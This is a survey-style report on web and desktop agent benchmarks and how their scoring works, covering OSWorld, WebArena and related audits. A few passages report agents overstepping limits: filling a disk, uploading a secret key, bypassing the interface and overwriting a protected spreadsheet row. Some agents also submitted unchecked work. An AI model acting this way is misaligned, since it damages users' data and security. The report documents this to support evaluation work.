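Steel.dev, which tracks published scores, lists a best result of 74.3% on the original WebArena, from February 2026, for a system that uses the open model DeepSeek-V3.2. This is close to the students' 78.24%, but testers have adapted the benchmark in different ways, and a difference of a few points between two systems tested differently means little. *Surfer 2* (2025), for instance, describes an agent that received extra instructions for each category of site. Five GPT-4.1 judges decided by majority vote on the answers that needed a model's assessment.

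### Hosted copies and the live web

Hosted copies allow every agent to be tested on the same pages and data, even years later, as long as somebody keeps the files available. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results for only 789 of WebArena Verified's 812 tasks, because the Wikipedia data for the other 23 could not be downloaded.

Copies are also simpler than the sites people use. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) lists features that copies often lack, including complicated date pickers, pages that load more content as the user scrolls, and pop-up banners. A live benchmark includes all of these without anyone having to build them.

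Tasks on live websites can change with the date and the user's location. Akkil and colleagues audited WebVoyager, a popular set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, and found 11 shortcomings. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in Bali in January 2024, which no agent can book today. Testers move the dates forward by different amounts, and a later date can take more clicks to reach in a calendar. The sports site ESPN may hide ice hockey from its homepage in some countries, and European visitors get cookie notices that Americans don't. About 15% of the tasks are too easy because they ask for facts, such as the men's 100-meter world record, that a model may know without opening the browser.

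Amazon and other websites sometimes show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. Some researchers count a CAPTCHA as a failure by the agent, and many don't say how they score it. Researchers also disagree about which tasks to keep. The makers of the agent Browser Use removed 55 tasks as impossible, but Akkil and colleagues consider many of them difficult but possible. Skyvern, another company promoting its own agent, changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars.

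Akkil and colleagues' repaired version has 535 tasks. It specifies the website the agent must use and sets dates relative to the day of the test. A person may solve a CAPTCHA for the agent, and the tester may retry a task after an outage but not after the agent's mistake. Two reviewers grade each result by hand.

On this version, OpenAI's browser agent Operator scored 68.6%, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was wrong, because Akkil and colleagues had replaced easy tasks with harder ones and failed any agent that found the answer on a different site. Most of these researchers work for Emergence AI, which has its own web agent. Operator completed every task on Apple's website but only 35% of those on Booking.com, so a different mix of sites could easily move the overall score by 10 points or more.

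*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) reproduces some of the live web's faults under controlled conditions, using a relay between the browser and the site that delays pages or replaces them with error messages. On 660 WebArena tasks, an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded 12.4% of the time without faults. Simulated network errors cut this to 3.7%, and server errors to 5.3%. The average rollout shrank from 12.6 steps to about 3, because the agent tended to declare the task impossible when a person would have refreshed the page.

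Kara and colleagues then added an instruction to refresh after an error. Success on WebArena recovered to 7.1% with network errors and 9.0% with server errors. On WebVoyager, network errors had reduced success from 42% to 2%, and the instruction brought it back to 41%. The instruction did not help with network errors on REAL, a set of imitation commercial sites, where success stayed around 4%.

So at least part of the weakness came from a missing line in the prompt. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may recover without being told. The 2026 version of *WAREX* reports that training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of recovery raised its recovery rate by 88.9% in relative terms. The experiments still show that ordinary hosted benchmarks don't test whether an agent can cope when pages fail to load, because their pages nearly always load.

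### WebArena-Pro: 20 sites and a fresh start for every task

WebArena-Pro, by Kerboua and colleagues, keeps the hosted approach and extends it to 20 applications modeled on services such as Slack, Spotify, Figma and Airbnb. It has 300 tasks, no two of which share a template. Of these, 96 involve more than one application, and 79 depend on audio or video. An agent can request a transcript of a recording or still frames from a video, and some models can process the audio and video directly.

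Before each task, the harness starts a new container with the original data, so nothing carries over and many tasks can run at once.

Each task has a short list of criteria, and the agent must meet all of them. In one task on the file-storage program Nextcloud, the agent has to read a project's chat and record the news in a file. The criteria are that:

- the agent viewed the chat history of Project Alpha;
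- it typed "Client Meeting Update" as the name of a new file;
- the file says that the client meeting moved to next Thursday;
- the file exists in the Nextcloud directory.

If the expected result is unambiguous, such as an exact name, a single program checks it. For other results, a second program looks for patterns in the agent's actions if the first check fails, and a model reads the trajectory if the second fails too. The extra checks give credit to agents that found an unexpected but valid solution, but they can also add false passes because a criterion has up to three chances to pass.

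An earlier version of *WebArena-Pro* reported a best score of 37.0%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By November 2026, two agents had reached 62.3%, both with a limit of 50 browser actions. The table shows some of the November results. Its costs cover all 300 tasks but not the machines that host the sites.

| Agent | All tasks | One site | Several sites | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.3% | 67.2% | 52.1% | $166 |
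| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | 65.7% | 55.2% | $386 |
| OpenCode with Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 66.2% | 49.0% | $340 |
| OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | 55.7% | 59.8% | 46.9% | $689 |
| GenericAgent with Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3% | 32.8% | 9.4% | about $800 |

The top three agents are nearly tied, with scores from 60.7% to 62.3%, a difference of only five tasks. All the agents did worse on tasks that required using several sites.

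Newer models probably account for much of the rise from 37.0%, but the scaffold also changed. Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode are coding agents that Kerboua and colleagues equipped with browser tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 48.0% in OpenCode and 30.3% in GenericAgent, a simpler scaffold for web tasks. The two setups also differed in their inputs, because in GenericAgent the model received audio and video directly. Kerboua and colleagues warn against crediting differences in score to the model or the scaffold alone.

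The best agents' 38% failure rate also doesn't show how often they would fail at everyday browsing, because Kerboua and colleagues ran an agent on each candidate task while building the benchmark and discarded the tasks it solved at the first attempt.

Some of the audio and video tasks could be solved without the audio or video. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 26.6% of the 79 tasks without any media tools and 57.0% with them. Titles and thumbnails often revealed the answer. On the 43 tasks where they did not, the model solved 14.0% without the tools and 48.8% with them.

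### Longer tasks across the live web

In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) instead built long tasks for real websites. They recruited 248 people to label their own browsing histories, then used a model to combine related sessions into larger projects. Tasks that they wrote or generated separately brought the total to 200. The instructions average 272 words. One task is to make a spreadsheet of exactly 10 knee surgeons in New York whose profile pages mention the right operations, and to leave each page open in its own tab.

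A model judge checks about six criteria per task. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the April 2026 tests, met all of them on 44.5% of tasks. It completed 97.8% of the easy tasks, 71.7% of the medium ones and 11.0% of the hard ones, which make up more than half of the benchmark.

The limit of 100 steps explains some of this. Opus 4.6 reached it on 39% of tasks, and it completed many more when Jang and colleagues doubled the limit. But it also managed its time badly. In 6 of the 12 rollouts where it met no criteria, it kept gathering information and never produced the required document. A rollout of 100 steps took about 30 minutes and cost $2.50.

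Opus 4.6 handled broken pages better than GPT-4o had in the WAREX tests. When a site refused access, Opus sometimes found an old copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. This is resourceful, but the copy may be too old for tasks that need current information, such as looking up today's class schedule.

Using real sites also limits the tasks researchers can give an agent. Jang and colleagues mostly chose tasks that involved searching, reading and comparing, and avoided purchases and form submissions because these would affect real businesses. To test whether an agent can place an order or delete the right customer's reviews, researchers still need a copy of the site that they can safely damage.

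## Desktop tasks: OSWorld and its successors

A browser agent works on web pages, but most office jobs also involve files, spreadsheets, image editors and other programs. OSWorld tests agents on a whole computer. Its tasks run on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system, with free programs such as the browser Chrome, the office suite LibreOffice, the image editor GIMP and the code editor VS Code. Xie and colleagues took some tasks from forums and tutorials and wrote others themselves. About a third of all the tasks involve more than one program.

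### How OSWorld runs a task

Each of the 369 tasks has a configuration file that lists the files to load, the programs to open and what to do when the agent stops. The harness restores the virtual machine and then follows this file, so an agent can start in the middle of a job, with a document open and the cursor on a particular line.

At each step, the scaffold sends the model a screenshot, an accessibility tree of the open windows, or both. The model replies with a few lines of Python that control the mouse and keyboard through the pyautogui package. For example, `pyautogui.click(640, 360)` clicks the point 640 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 360 from the top. The first OSWorld agents often clicked in the wrong place and had too little knowledge of how the programs worked.

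When the agent stops, the harness does any remaining preparation, such as saving an open document. It then retrieves what the checker needs, which may be a file, a program's settings or the address of the current web page, and runs the checker. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 checking functions for the benchmark, because a function that compares two spreadsheets cannot check a photo or a browser setting.

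About 8% of OSWorld's 369 tasks are impossible, usually because they require something the program can't do, and the agent passes by saying so. Another eight tasks depend on Google Drive and often fail during setup. Testers may leave out these eight, so some scores cover only 361 tasks.

### One task: zooming out of a spreadsheet

In one task, a user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big for them to click the right one and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". The harness restores the virtual machine and opens the spreadsheet in LibreOffice Calc at 260% zoom.

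The agent receives a screenshot of a spreadsheet with a few huge cells and a zoom slider in the bottom right corner. It might zoom out by clicking the minus sign beside the slider, or by holding the control key and scrolling. The next screenshot shows smaller cells and the new zoom level. If the result looks right, the agent declares the task done.

Saving the spreadsheet records its zoom level in the file, so the harness can save the file, copy it out of the virtual machine and read the number. The checker passes any level below 260%. An agent that did nothing or zoomed in would fail.

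The research group Epoch AI found that an agent could pass this check even if it clicked in the wrong place on the zoom bar and shrank the sheet to 10%, which is too small to read.

### The 2025 repair

Before releasing OSWorld in April 2024, its creators spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks. AI companies and other users still reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the University of Hong Kong group behind the benchmark fixed them, which took about ten people roughly two months. The faults were of several kinds:

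- **Changing websites.** Some tasks used live sites, which blocked agents as robots or changed their pages. One task required a download option that speedtest.net had since removed.
- **Unreliable setup.** One task asks the agent to paste a screenshot at the cursor's position in a document. The harness placed the cursor on the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times, which worked only if LibreOffice had finished loading.
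- **Vague instructions.** A request to fill "all blank cells" could refer to the whole sheet or to one part of it.
- **Checkers that rejected good work.** If a user wants the first two paragraphs double-spaced, the empty line between them can have either spacing, but the checker accepted only one. Another task, about changing the background in VS Code, was supposed to be impossible until agents found an extension that did it.

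XLANG Lab replaced some websites, made the harness wait for programs to open and added more accepted answers. It also moved the benchmark to cloud machines to run more tasks at once. The group says it mainly changed the checkers and edited instructions only when it had to, to keep old and new scores roughly comparable. But Epoch AI found that the July 2025 release had changed most of the instructions, and that XLANG Lab had changed another 10% since then. Even if many of those edits were minor, an OSWorld score is hard to interpret without the date of the test.

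Researchers who found a broken task often fixed their own copy without telling anyone, and some changed tasks in ways that raised their scores. To address this as part of the repair, XLANG Lab now offers to run other groups' agents itself and publishes the results as verified.

### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI reviewed the repaired benchmark. One researcher classified all 361 tasks that don't need Google Drive, and another gave a second opinion on a random sample. They concluded that:

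- about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where the user types commands;
- in a further 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts;
- about 10% have errors serious enough to make them invalid;
- about 10% depend on live data from the internet.

Almost half of OSWorld's tasks require little use of windows, menus and buttons. In one task, for example, a user wants every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet filled with the value above it. A person would do this in LibreOffice, but an agent can find the file and change it with a short script. This is a good way to help the user, but it means a model can raise its OSWorld score by getting better at programming without getting better at using a mouse.

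Epoch AI found some checks that accept wrong results, such as the lax zoom check, and others that reject correct ones. The stored answer for a median price in one task was 24.93, when the correct figure was 25.27. In another task, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checker also requires pickup and return at noon, which the user never mentions.

Many other tasks were ambiguous without being clearly broken. In one, the instruction is to align text boxes on three slides, which could mean moving the boxes or aligning the text inside them. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the task was fair. People who knew more about making slides tended to find such instructions clearer, so some of these tasks test familiarity with office conventions as well as skill with the software.

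### Scores above the human estimate

The best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks in April 2024. When XLANG Lab tested agents on the repaired version in July 2025, the best system, CoAct-1, scored 60.76%. The scaffold made a large difference at that time. OpenAI's o3 scored at most 23.0% in a basic setup and 56.0% in Agent S2.5, a scaffold built for computer use.

*OSWorld 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% by mid-2026. R&D World lists 83.4% for the same model, 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. All of these scores are above the human estimate of about 72%.

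That estimate is a weak baseline. The students in the original study were new to the software, and they attempted the tasks before the repair, so some of their failures must have been due to faulty tasks. An experienced office worker would probably score higher on the current version.

Even a fair win over skilled people would have shown only that agents could do small jobs. The median task took the students about two minutes. In an analysis that Epoch AI cites, the median task required a minimum of six actions (clicks, key presses or text entries). A typical task is to fill the background of an open image with green. Only 12% of the tasks needed more than 20 actions, and 5% more than 50.

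The original tasks also leave out much of what makes office work difficult. They rarely involve more than two programs, and the information an agent needs is usually in the instruction or already on the screen. The request never changes partway through a task. If something is unclear, the agent has to guess, because XLANG Lab instructed agents not to ask questions.

### Longer workflows in OSWorld 2.0

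XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 to test those missing parts. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. Almost 70% of the tasks take more than an hour.

In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim. It has to read the company's guidelines, which are open on the screen, to learn which account codes to use and which documents to attach. It then looks for receipts in an email account and compares them with charges on a bank account. One receipt contains several amounts, only one of which belongs in the claim. The form also requires an employee number that appears only in an earlier expense report. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes one figure. If the evidence is still incomplete or contradictory, the agent should ask the user before submitting the claim.

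The benchmark hosts 31 websites itself, including the email account, the bank and the expense system. Others imitate team chat, visa applications and insurance claims. Because the designers control the sites, they can keep names, dates and amounts consistent across a fictional user's email, files and bank records.

In ten tasks, the harness sends emails or chat messages that change the task while the agent is working. In a purchase-order task, one message overrides an earlier rule, and a later one changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. An agent that reads its messages only once, at the start, will follow outdated instructions.

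Six tasks require the agent to ask the user for something. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and answers only from facts written for that task. In one task, the agent is filling in a student visa form and the financial evidence is missing. The agent can get the evidence by asking, but weaker agents submitted the form without it.

Other tasks contain conflicting information. In a September 2026 talk on *OSWorld 2.0*, Mengqi Yuan gave the example of buying two adjacent concert seats. Two available seats look adjacent on the seating chart, but the page's code shows that they aren't.

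Trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks after learning the software from tutorials and manuals. Language models could suggest ideas quickly, but their proposals often relied on unrealistic files or strung unrelated jobs together. Two people completed every candidate task to confirm that it was possible. The designers also ran several agents on each one to find correct solutions that the checker rejected and incorrect ones that it accepted. For example, if the task is to find the shortest walking route, a checker that tests only the stops would accept a driving route.

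### How agents failed at launch

OSWorld 2.0 divides each task into an average of about 27 weighted checkpoints, and a task counts as complete only if the agent passes all of them. The best agent in the launch tests, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, with a partial score of 49.5%. Most runs therefore passed some checkpoints but failed at least one.

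The designers read the trajectories and found that agents could usually click, type and write code well enough. The agents more often forgot a requirement, missed a new message, guessed instead of asking, or submitted work without checking it. Yuan said an agent might read a number near the start and get it wrong around step 300, even after handling a harder part of the task correctly.

Two models failed the purchase-order task in different ways. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 worked more through the on-screen interface and kept the spreadsheet intact, but missed one of the approvals. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, file operations and requests to software, while Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between those methods and the on-screen interface. These figures come from one run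 per model, so they don't show which approach is better.

Some failures resulted from the screenshot loop. On a hotel booking page, an advertisement moves continuously. The agent locates the close button in a screenshot, but the advertisement has moved by the time it clicks. A person would close it easily. This helps explain why only 11.1% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour were easy for agents, while 44.4% were hard.

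Agents also took risks to finish their work. One noticed the computer had 398 MB of free disk space and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which filled the disk. Another uploaded a project to a code-hosting site with a secret access key in its files. In about a third of the 216 rollouts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 that the designers examined, the agent bypassed the visible interface, for example by reading data from inside the browser. OSWorld 2.0 reports such safety problems separately, so an agent can complete a task and still do something its user would object to.

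### Results since the launch

Scores rose quickly over the next few months, but the published figures are easy to misread. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports a "first-attempt success rate" of 70.57%. Steel.dev lists this as a partial score, although the label suggests binary completion. Anthropic's retest of Opus 5, reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, supports Steel.dev's listing, with a partial score of 75.4% and binary completion of 39.6%.

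The table combines those results with scores from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard and scores that OpenAI and Google report for their own models.

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Benchmark's designers, June tasks |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI, separate entry |
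| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | Anthropic, August tasks with further fixes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, August tasks with further fixes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | not listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, offline subset of the August tasks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not listed | 69.2% | Google, offline subset, best of three runs |

Snorkel AI lists two scores for Opus 5 at the same reasoning setting, almost 13 points apart, and does not explain the difference. The August update changed tasks and grading, so the scores may come from different versions of the benchmark. Anthropic fixed further problems in the tasks before running its own tests and warns against comparing the results with earlier ones. It also gave Fable 5.1 a zero whenever safeguards interrupted a task, which probably lowered the model's score.

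The ranking of models can depend on the measure used. Epoch AI charts binary completion, while Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score. Simular's agent Sai has a partial score of 73.0% on Steel.dev, higher than Muse Spark 1.3 in the table, but it completed only 28.25% of the tasks.

In early December 2026, the best agents on Snorkel AI's leaderboard finished roughly two tasks in five, about twice the share at launch. The leaderboard had no entries for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or any GPT-6 model, so the best available agents may do better.

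### Success by task length

In the launch tests, longer tasks were much harder to finish. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. For tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, no model in the comparison exceeded 10%, and none completed a longer task. Because the 108 tasks are split into several small groups, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the overall decline is clear.

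Newer agents must be finishing some of the longer tasks. About 30% of the benchmark's tasks take a person an hour or less. Even if Fable 5.1 completed all of those, it would need to finish about one in six of the others to reach 41.7%, assuming the August tasks have a similar mix of lengths.

A simple calculation shows why length could matter so much. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, one wrong step ruins the task, and errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another. The probability of completing a task with n steps is then:

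P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 74% of 30-step tasks (0.99³⁰) and 5% of 300-step tasks (0.99³⁰⁰). To complete half of the 300-step tasks, it would need to get 99.77% of its steps right.

The formula gives a rough idea of the problem but doesn't fit the results well. The original OSWorld tasks take agents about 30 steps on average, so Claude Opus 4.8's score of 83.5% would correspond to 99.4% reliability per step. On OSWorld 2.0, the same model averaged about 190 steps when limited to one action at a time. At that reliability, the formula predicts that it would complete about 32% of tasks, but it completed 18.5%. Individual steps in OSWorld 2.0 are probably harder too, since the agent has to remember more and find information it wasn't given.

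The estimated reliability per step also depends on what counts as a step. When Opus 4.8 could make several tool calls at once, it took only 103 steps and completed 20.6% of the tasks. Those figures imply a reliability of 98.5% per step, compared with 99.1% when it made one call at a time. The estimate is lower because each step contained more work, not because the model had become less reliable.

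### Recovery and linked errors

The formula treats every mistake as final, but an agent can often undo one. If it opens the wrong menu, it can see the problem in the next screenshot, close the menu and try again. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes. Only 0.1% of its steps leave lasting damage, so it completes 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%, of the 300-step tasks. Without the repairs, tasks would have to be ten times shorter for it to succeed as often.

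The agents in the launch tests spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from errors and repairing earlier work. This low share is consistent with the many rollouts in which agents submitted work without checking it, though it doesn't measure how many mistakes they fixed, since a good repair may take only one click.

Errors are also correlated, which can make the formula too pessimistic. If an agent makes 30 mistakes across ten rollouts of 300 steps each, 1% of its steps are wrong. If those mistakes occur at random, a rollout contains three on average, and only about one in 20 contains none. But if the agent opens the wrong file in three rollouts and makes all 30 mistakes in those, the other seven succeed, even though the error rate per step is still 1%.

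Within a single rollout, one error can make the next more likely. Wu, Ai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *OS-Marathon* with 100 repetitive tasks that take people roughly 50 to 200 steps, such as entering a stack of receipts into an expense report. If the agent puts one receipt in the wrong field, the mistake can displace the next entry and make the total wrong, even if the agent reads every later receipt correctly.

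Agents do well on short tasks, but Wu and colleagues found that dividing a long task into short ones didn't help. They had a coordinating program assign the items to separate agents, which all worked on the same report, so each one inherited the mistakes of those before it.

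## Scoring a finished rollout

Every success rate depends on a checker, which may run tests, inspect the files and records the agent left behind, or use a language model to judge the result. Checkers sometimes pass a rollout that didn't complete the task (a false success) or reject one that did (a false failure).

### Three ways to check the work

| Method | Evidence it needs | Cost | Common errors |
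|---|---|---|---|
| Running tests | The changed code and a sandbox that can run it | Machine time, plus people's time to write the tests | Rejects valid solutions that the tests don't allow for; passes code with faults they don't cover |
| Inspecting the final state | Files, database records, settings or page addresses | A short program for each kind of result; very little to run | Rejects harmless differences; misses damage elsewhere |
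| Asking a model | Screenshots, actions, the agent's answer or its output | One or more model calls per rollout | Accepts false claims; misses details; gives different verdicts on the same work |

Tests suit code because a computer can run the code and compare its behavior with what the project needs. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that checking took little of the average coding rollout's time, although a few checks took far longer than the rest. *SWE-ABS* (2026) says that passing the developers' tests is necessary but not sufficient for a patch to be correct. The tests may never run part of the changed code, or may run it without checking the behavior that matters. OpenAI's audits found that some tests reject correct fixes, so passing isn't always necessary.

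State checks work best when only one result is right, such as a particular record in a database, and less well when an answer can take several forms. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of 1,302 web rollouts with expert verdicts, includes a successful rollout that the official checker marked as a failure because the answer had to match "Acadia National Park" exactly. The repairs to WebArena and OSWorld made their checkers more tolerant, but designers still have to anticipate the variations. A state check also misses anything it doesn't inspect. A check for only a new flight booking will pass an agent that made the booking but also canceled another one by mistake.

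A model judge can score results that are hard to describe in code, such as whether an email suits the situation. It can also process the whole trajectory and detect mistakes that don't show in the final state. Its scores are less predictable than a program's, so some designers use a model judge only when a program would be inadequate.

### Binary completion and partial scores

On a long task, the checker tests many things, and the benchmark has to combine the results into a score. Suppose a benchmark has N tasks. Let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the agent passes checkpoint j of task i, and 0 if it doesn't, and let wᵢⱼ be the weight of that checkpoint. The two usual scores are:

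binary completion = (1/N) × Σᵢ ∏ⱼ cᵢⱼ

partial score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (Σⱼ wᵢⱼcᵢⱼ ÷ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ)

The product in the first formula is 1 only if the agent passes every checkpoint of the task. The second formula gives the share of the task's weight that the agent earned.

If an *OSWorld 2.0* task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints, close to the benchmark's average of 27.25, an agent that passes 26 scores 0 for binary completion and about 96% for the partial score. If the task was an expense claim and the agent entered the wrong amount, zero is more accurate, because somebody will have to redo the claim. If the agent only misnamed an attachment, 96% seems fairer.

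The two scores can also rank agents differently, as they did with Sai and Muse Spark 1.3 on *OSWorld 2.0*. An agent that passes 26 of 27 checkpoints on every task has a partial score of 96% but completes no tasks. Another that completes half the tasks and makes no progress on the others scores 50% on both measures.

Partial scores depend heavily on how the designers divide a task. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn against overlapping criteria. If separate checkpoints cover the product, its price and the order total, an agent that chooses the wrong product fails all three for that one mistake. Models that write criteria also tend to add requirements that aren't in the task.

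Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. If the instruction is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, only one of the two purchases should count. Rosset and colleagues leave the criterion for the other purchase out of both the points earned and the points available.

They also score the agent's work separately from the result. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login page it has no password for can get full marks for its work, even though the user has no product. A partial score in *OSWorld 2.0* depends only on the final state, so 70% may not mean the same thing on two benchmarks.

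### How reliable model judges are

In *OSWorld 2.0*, model judges decide 11.53% of the total score and no more than half of the score on any task. They answer yes-or-no questions about details such as the appearance of an edited image. The designers tested four judges on 20 tasks, using three saved states per task, and compared their answers with people's. Agreement ranged from 93.0% to 98.5%, and the best one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, became the benchmark's standard judge. The judges were generally more reliable on text than on images.

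If the model-judged checkpoints carry average weight, a typical task has about three of them. At 98.5% accuracy, and assuming errors are independent, about 4% of tasks would contain at least one wrong judgment.

Judging a whole trajectory with a single verdict is much harder. Rosset and colleagues compared three judges on 140 web rollouts that their own experts labeled. The judge from WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites, receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not the list of actions. WebJudge receives the actions and a selection of screenshots but not the final answer, since the agent may have made it up. The researchers' own judge, Universal Verifier, receives all three kinds of evidence and picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion.

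| Judge | Model | Failed rollouts it passed | Successful rollouts it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% |

With a stronger model, the two older judges passed far fewer failed rollouts but also rejected more successful ones. Universal Verifier did best overall, but Rosset and colleagues had refined it over many experiments on the same 140 rollouts. On 106 other rollouts, labeled by outside annotators, it passed 8% of the failures and rejected 31% of the successes.

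The human labels aren't perfect either. When the outside annotators read Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They had probably missed some mistakes in the long recordings, though some annotators may have deferred to the verifier.

Like Senior SWE-bench's judge, the judge of MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, gives inconsistent verdicts. It compares an agent's answer with a list of facts. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave it the same input twice for each of 500 tasks, at the setting meant to minimize randomness, and its verdict changed on 72. It rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%, a rule that a few lines of code would apply without error, but it failed numbers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed numbers that were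 6% off on 40.

Letting the judge inspect the environment makes its passing verdicts more reliable. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 mini judged agents' work with and without tools for doing this. Depending on the kind of task, 53% to 76% of the rollouts it passed without tools were real successes, compared with 62% to 90% with tools. Using the tools takes extra model calls, whereas one version of WebJudge described in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) needs only two calls per trajectory.

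### An audit of 150 recorded failures

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for false failures in five benchmarks by examining 150 published rollouts that the official checkers had marked as failed. Of these, 57 came from three agents' runs on the repaired OSWorld and 93 from *AgentRewardBench*. The researchers spread the sample across agents and, for OSWorld, across types of software.

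Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently reviewed every rollout, including the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. They decided whether the agent had really failed, the checker had rejected good work, the task was broken, or the evidence was unclear. For genuine failures, they also identified the cause. Two groups of people then reviewed the 74 rollouts on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause, plus 30 on which they agreed, without knowing the models' answers. When the two groups agreed, their label was final, and when they disagreed, a majority vote decided it. The other 46 rollouts kept the label that both models had given.

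The reviewers concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong. Sampling error alone puts the likely range at 10.4% to 22.0%.

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Good work rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
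| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The errors had different causes. WebArena's text matching rejected acceptable answers, including a correct list of five book recommendations from a forum. AssistantBench's questions are about the open web, and agents ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that no longer worked. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. WorkArena, which uses ServiceNow's business software, checks specific fields in specific records. The reviewers found no wrong verdicts in its 24 rollouts, but with so few, the true error rate could still be above 10%.

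The overall figure also depends on who reviewed the rollouts. On the 104 rollouts that all the reviewers judged, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% according to Claude to 20.2% according to one of the human groups. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 cases of rejected good work instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

If the audit's average applied to an agent that scores 60%, crediting the good work that checkers rejected would add about 4 points. The share of wrong verdicts probably grows as agents improve, because a better agent has fewer real failures while the broken tasks and strict checkers stay the same.

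### How often failures pass as successes

Dong and colleagues sampled only recorded failures, so their audit could not measure false successes. The experts' labels in *AgentRewardBench* make it possible to measure both false successes and false failures. *An Illusion of Progress?* reports that 83.8% of the rollouts that the benchmarks' own rule-based checkers passed were real successes, so about 16% were false successes. The same checkers recognized only 55.9% of the real successes.

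That second figure is a share of successes, whereas the audit measured a share of failures, so the two don't conflict. Suppose agents succeed in 25 of 100 rollouts. At these rates, the checkers would pass 14 of the 25 and miss 11, and would wrongly pass about 3 others. They would record 83 failures, and 13% of those would be missed successes, close to the 10.7% that Dong and colleagues found. The agents would score 17% instead of 25%, because false failures outnumbered false successes on these benchmarks.

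On live websites, by contrast, a model usually does the judging, and it seems to pass failed work more often than it rejects good work. WebVoyager's own judge passed an agent based on GPT-5 on 90.6% of the tasks, while Universal Verifier passed the same agent on 71.0%. The true success rate is probably in between, since Universal Verifier rejects some good work.

For repository tasks, the best evidence comes from adding tests. *SWE-ABS* used models to write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing SWE-bench Verified tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. According to a review, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches, or about 20%. Some of those patches may have been correct, because an earlier check found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests tied to details of the gold patch. The researchers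 revised or removed these tests before the final count, but they could have missed others.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) estimates that project maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass SWE-bench and were written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. But the agents could not revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would, and a maintainer may reject a patch that works.
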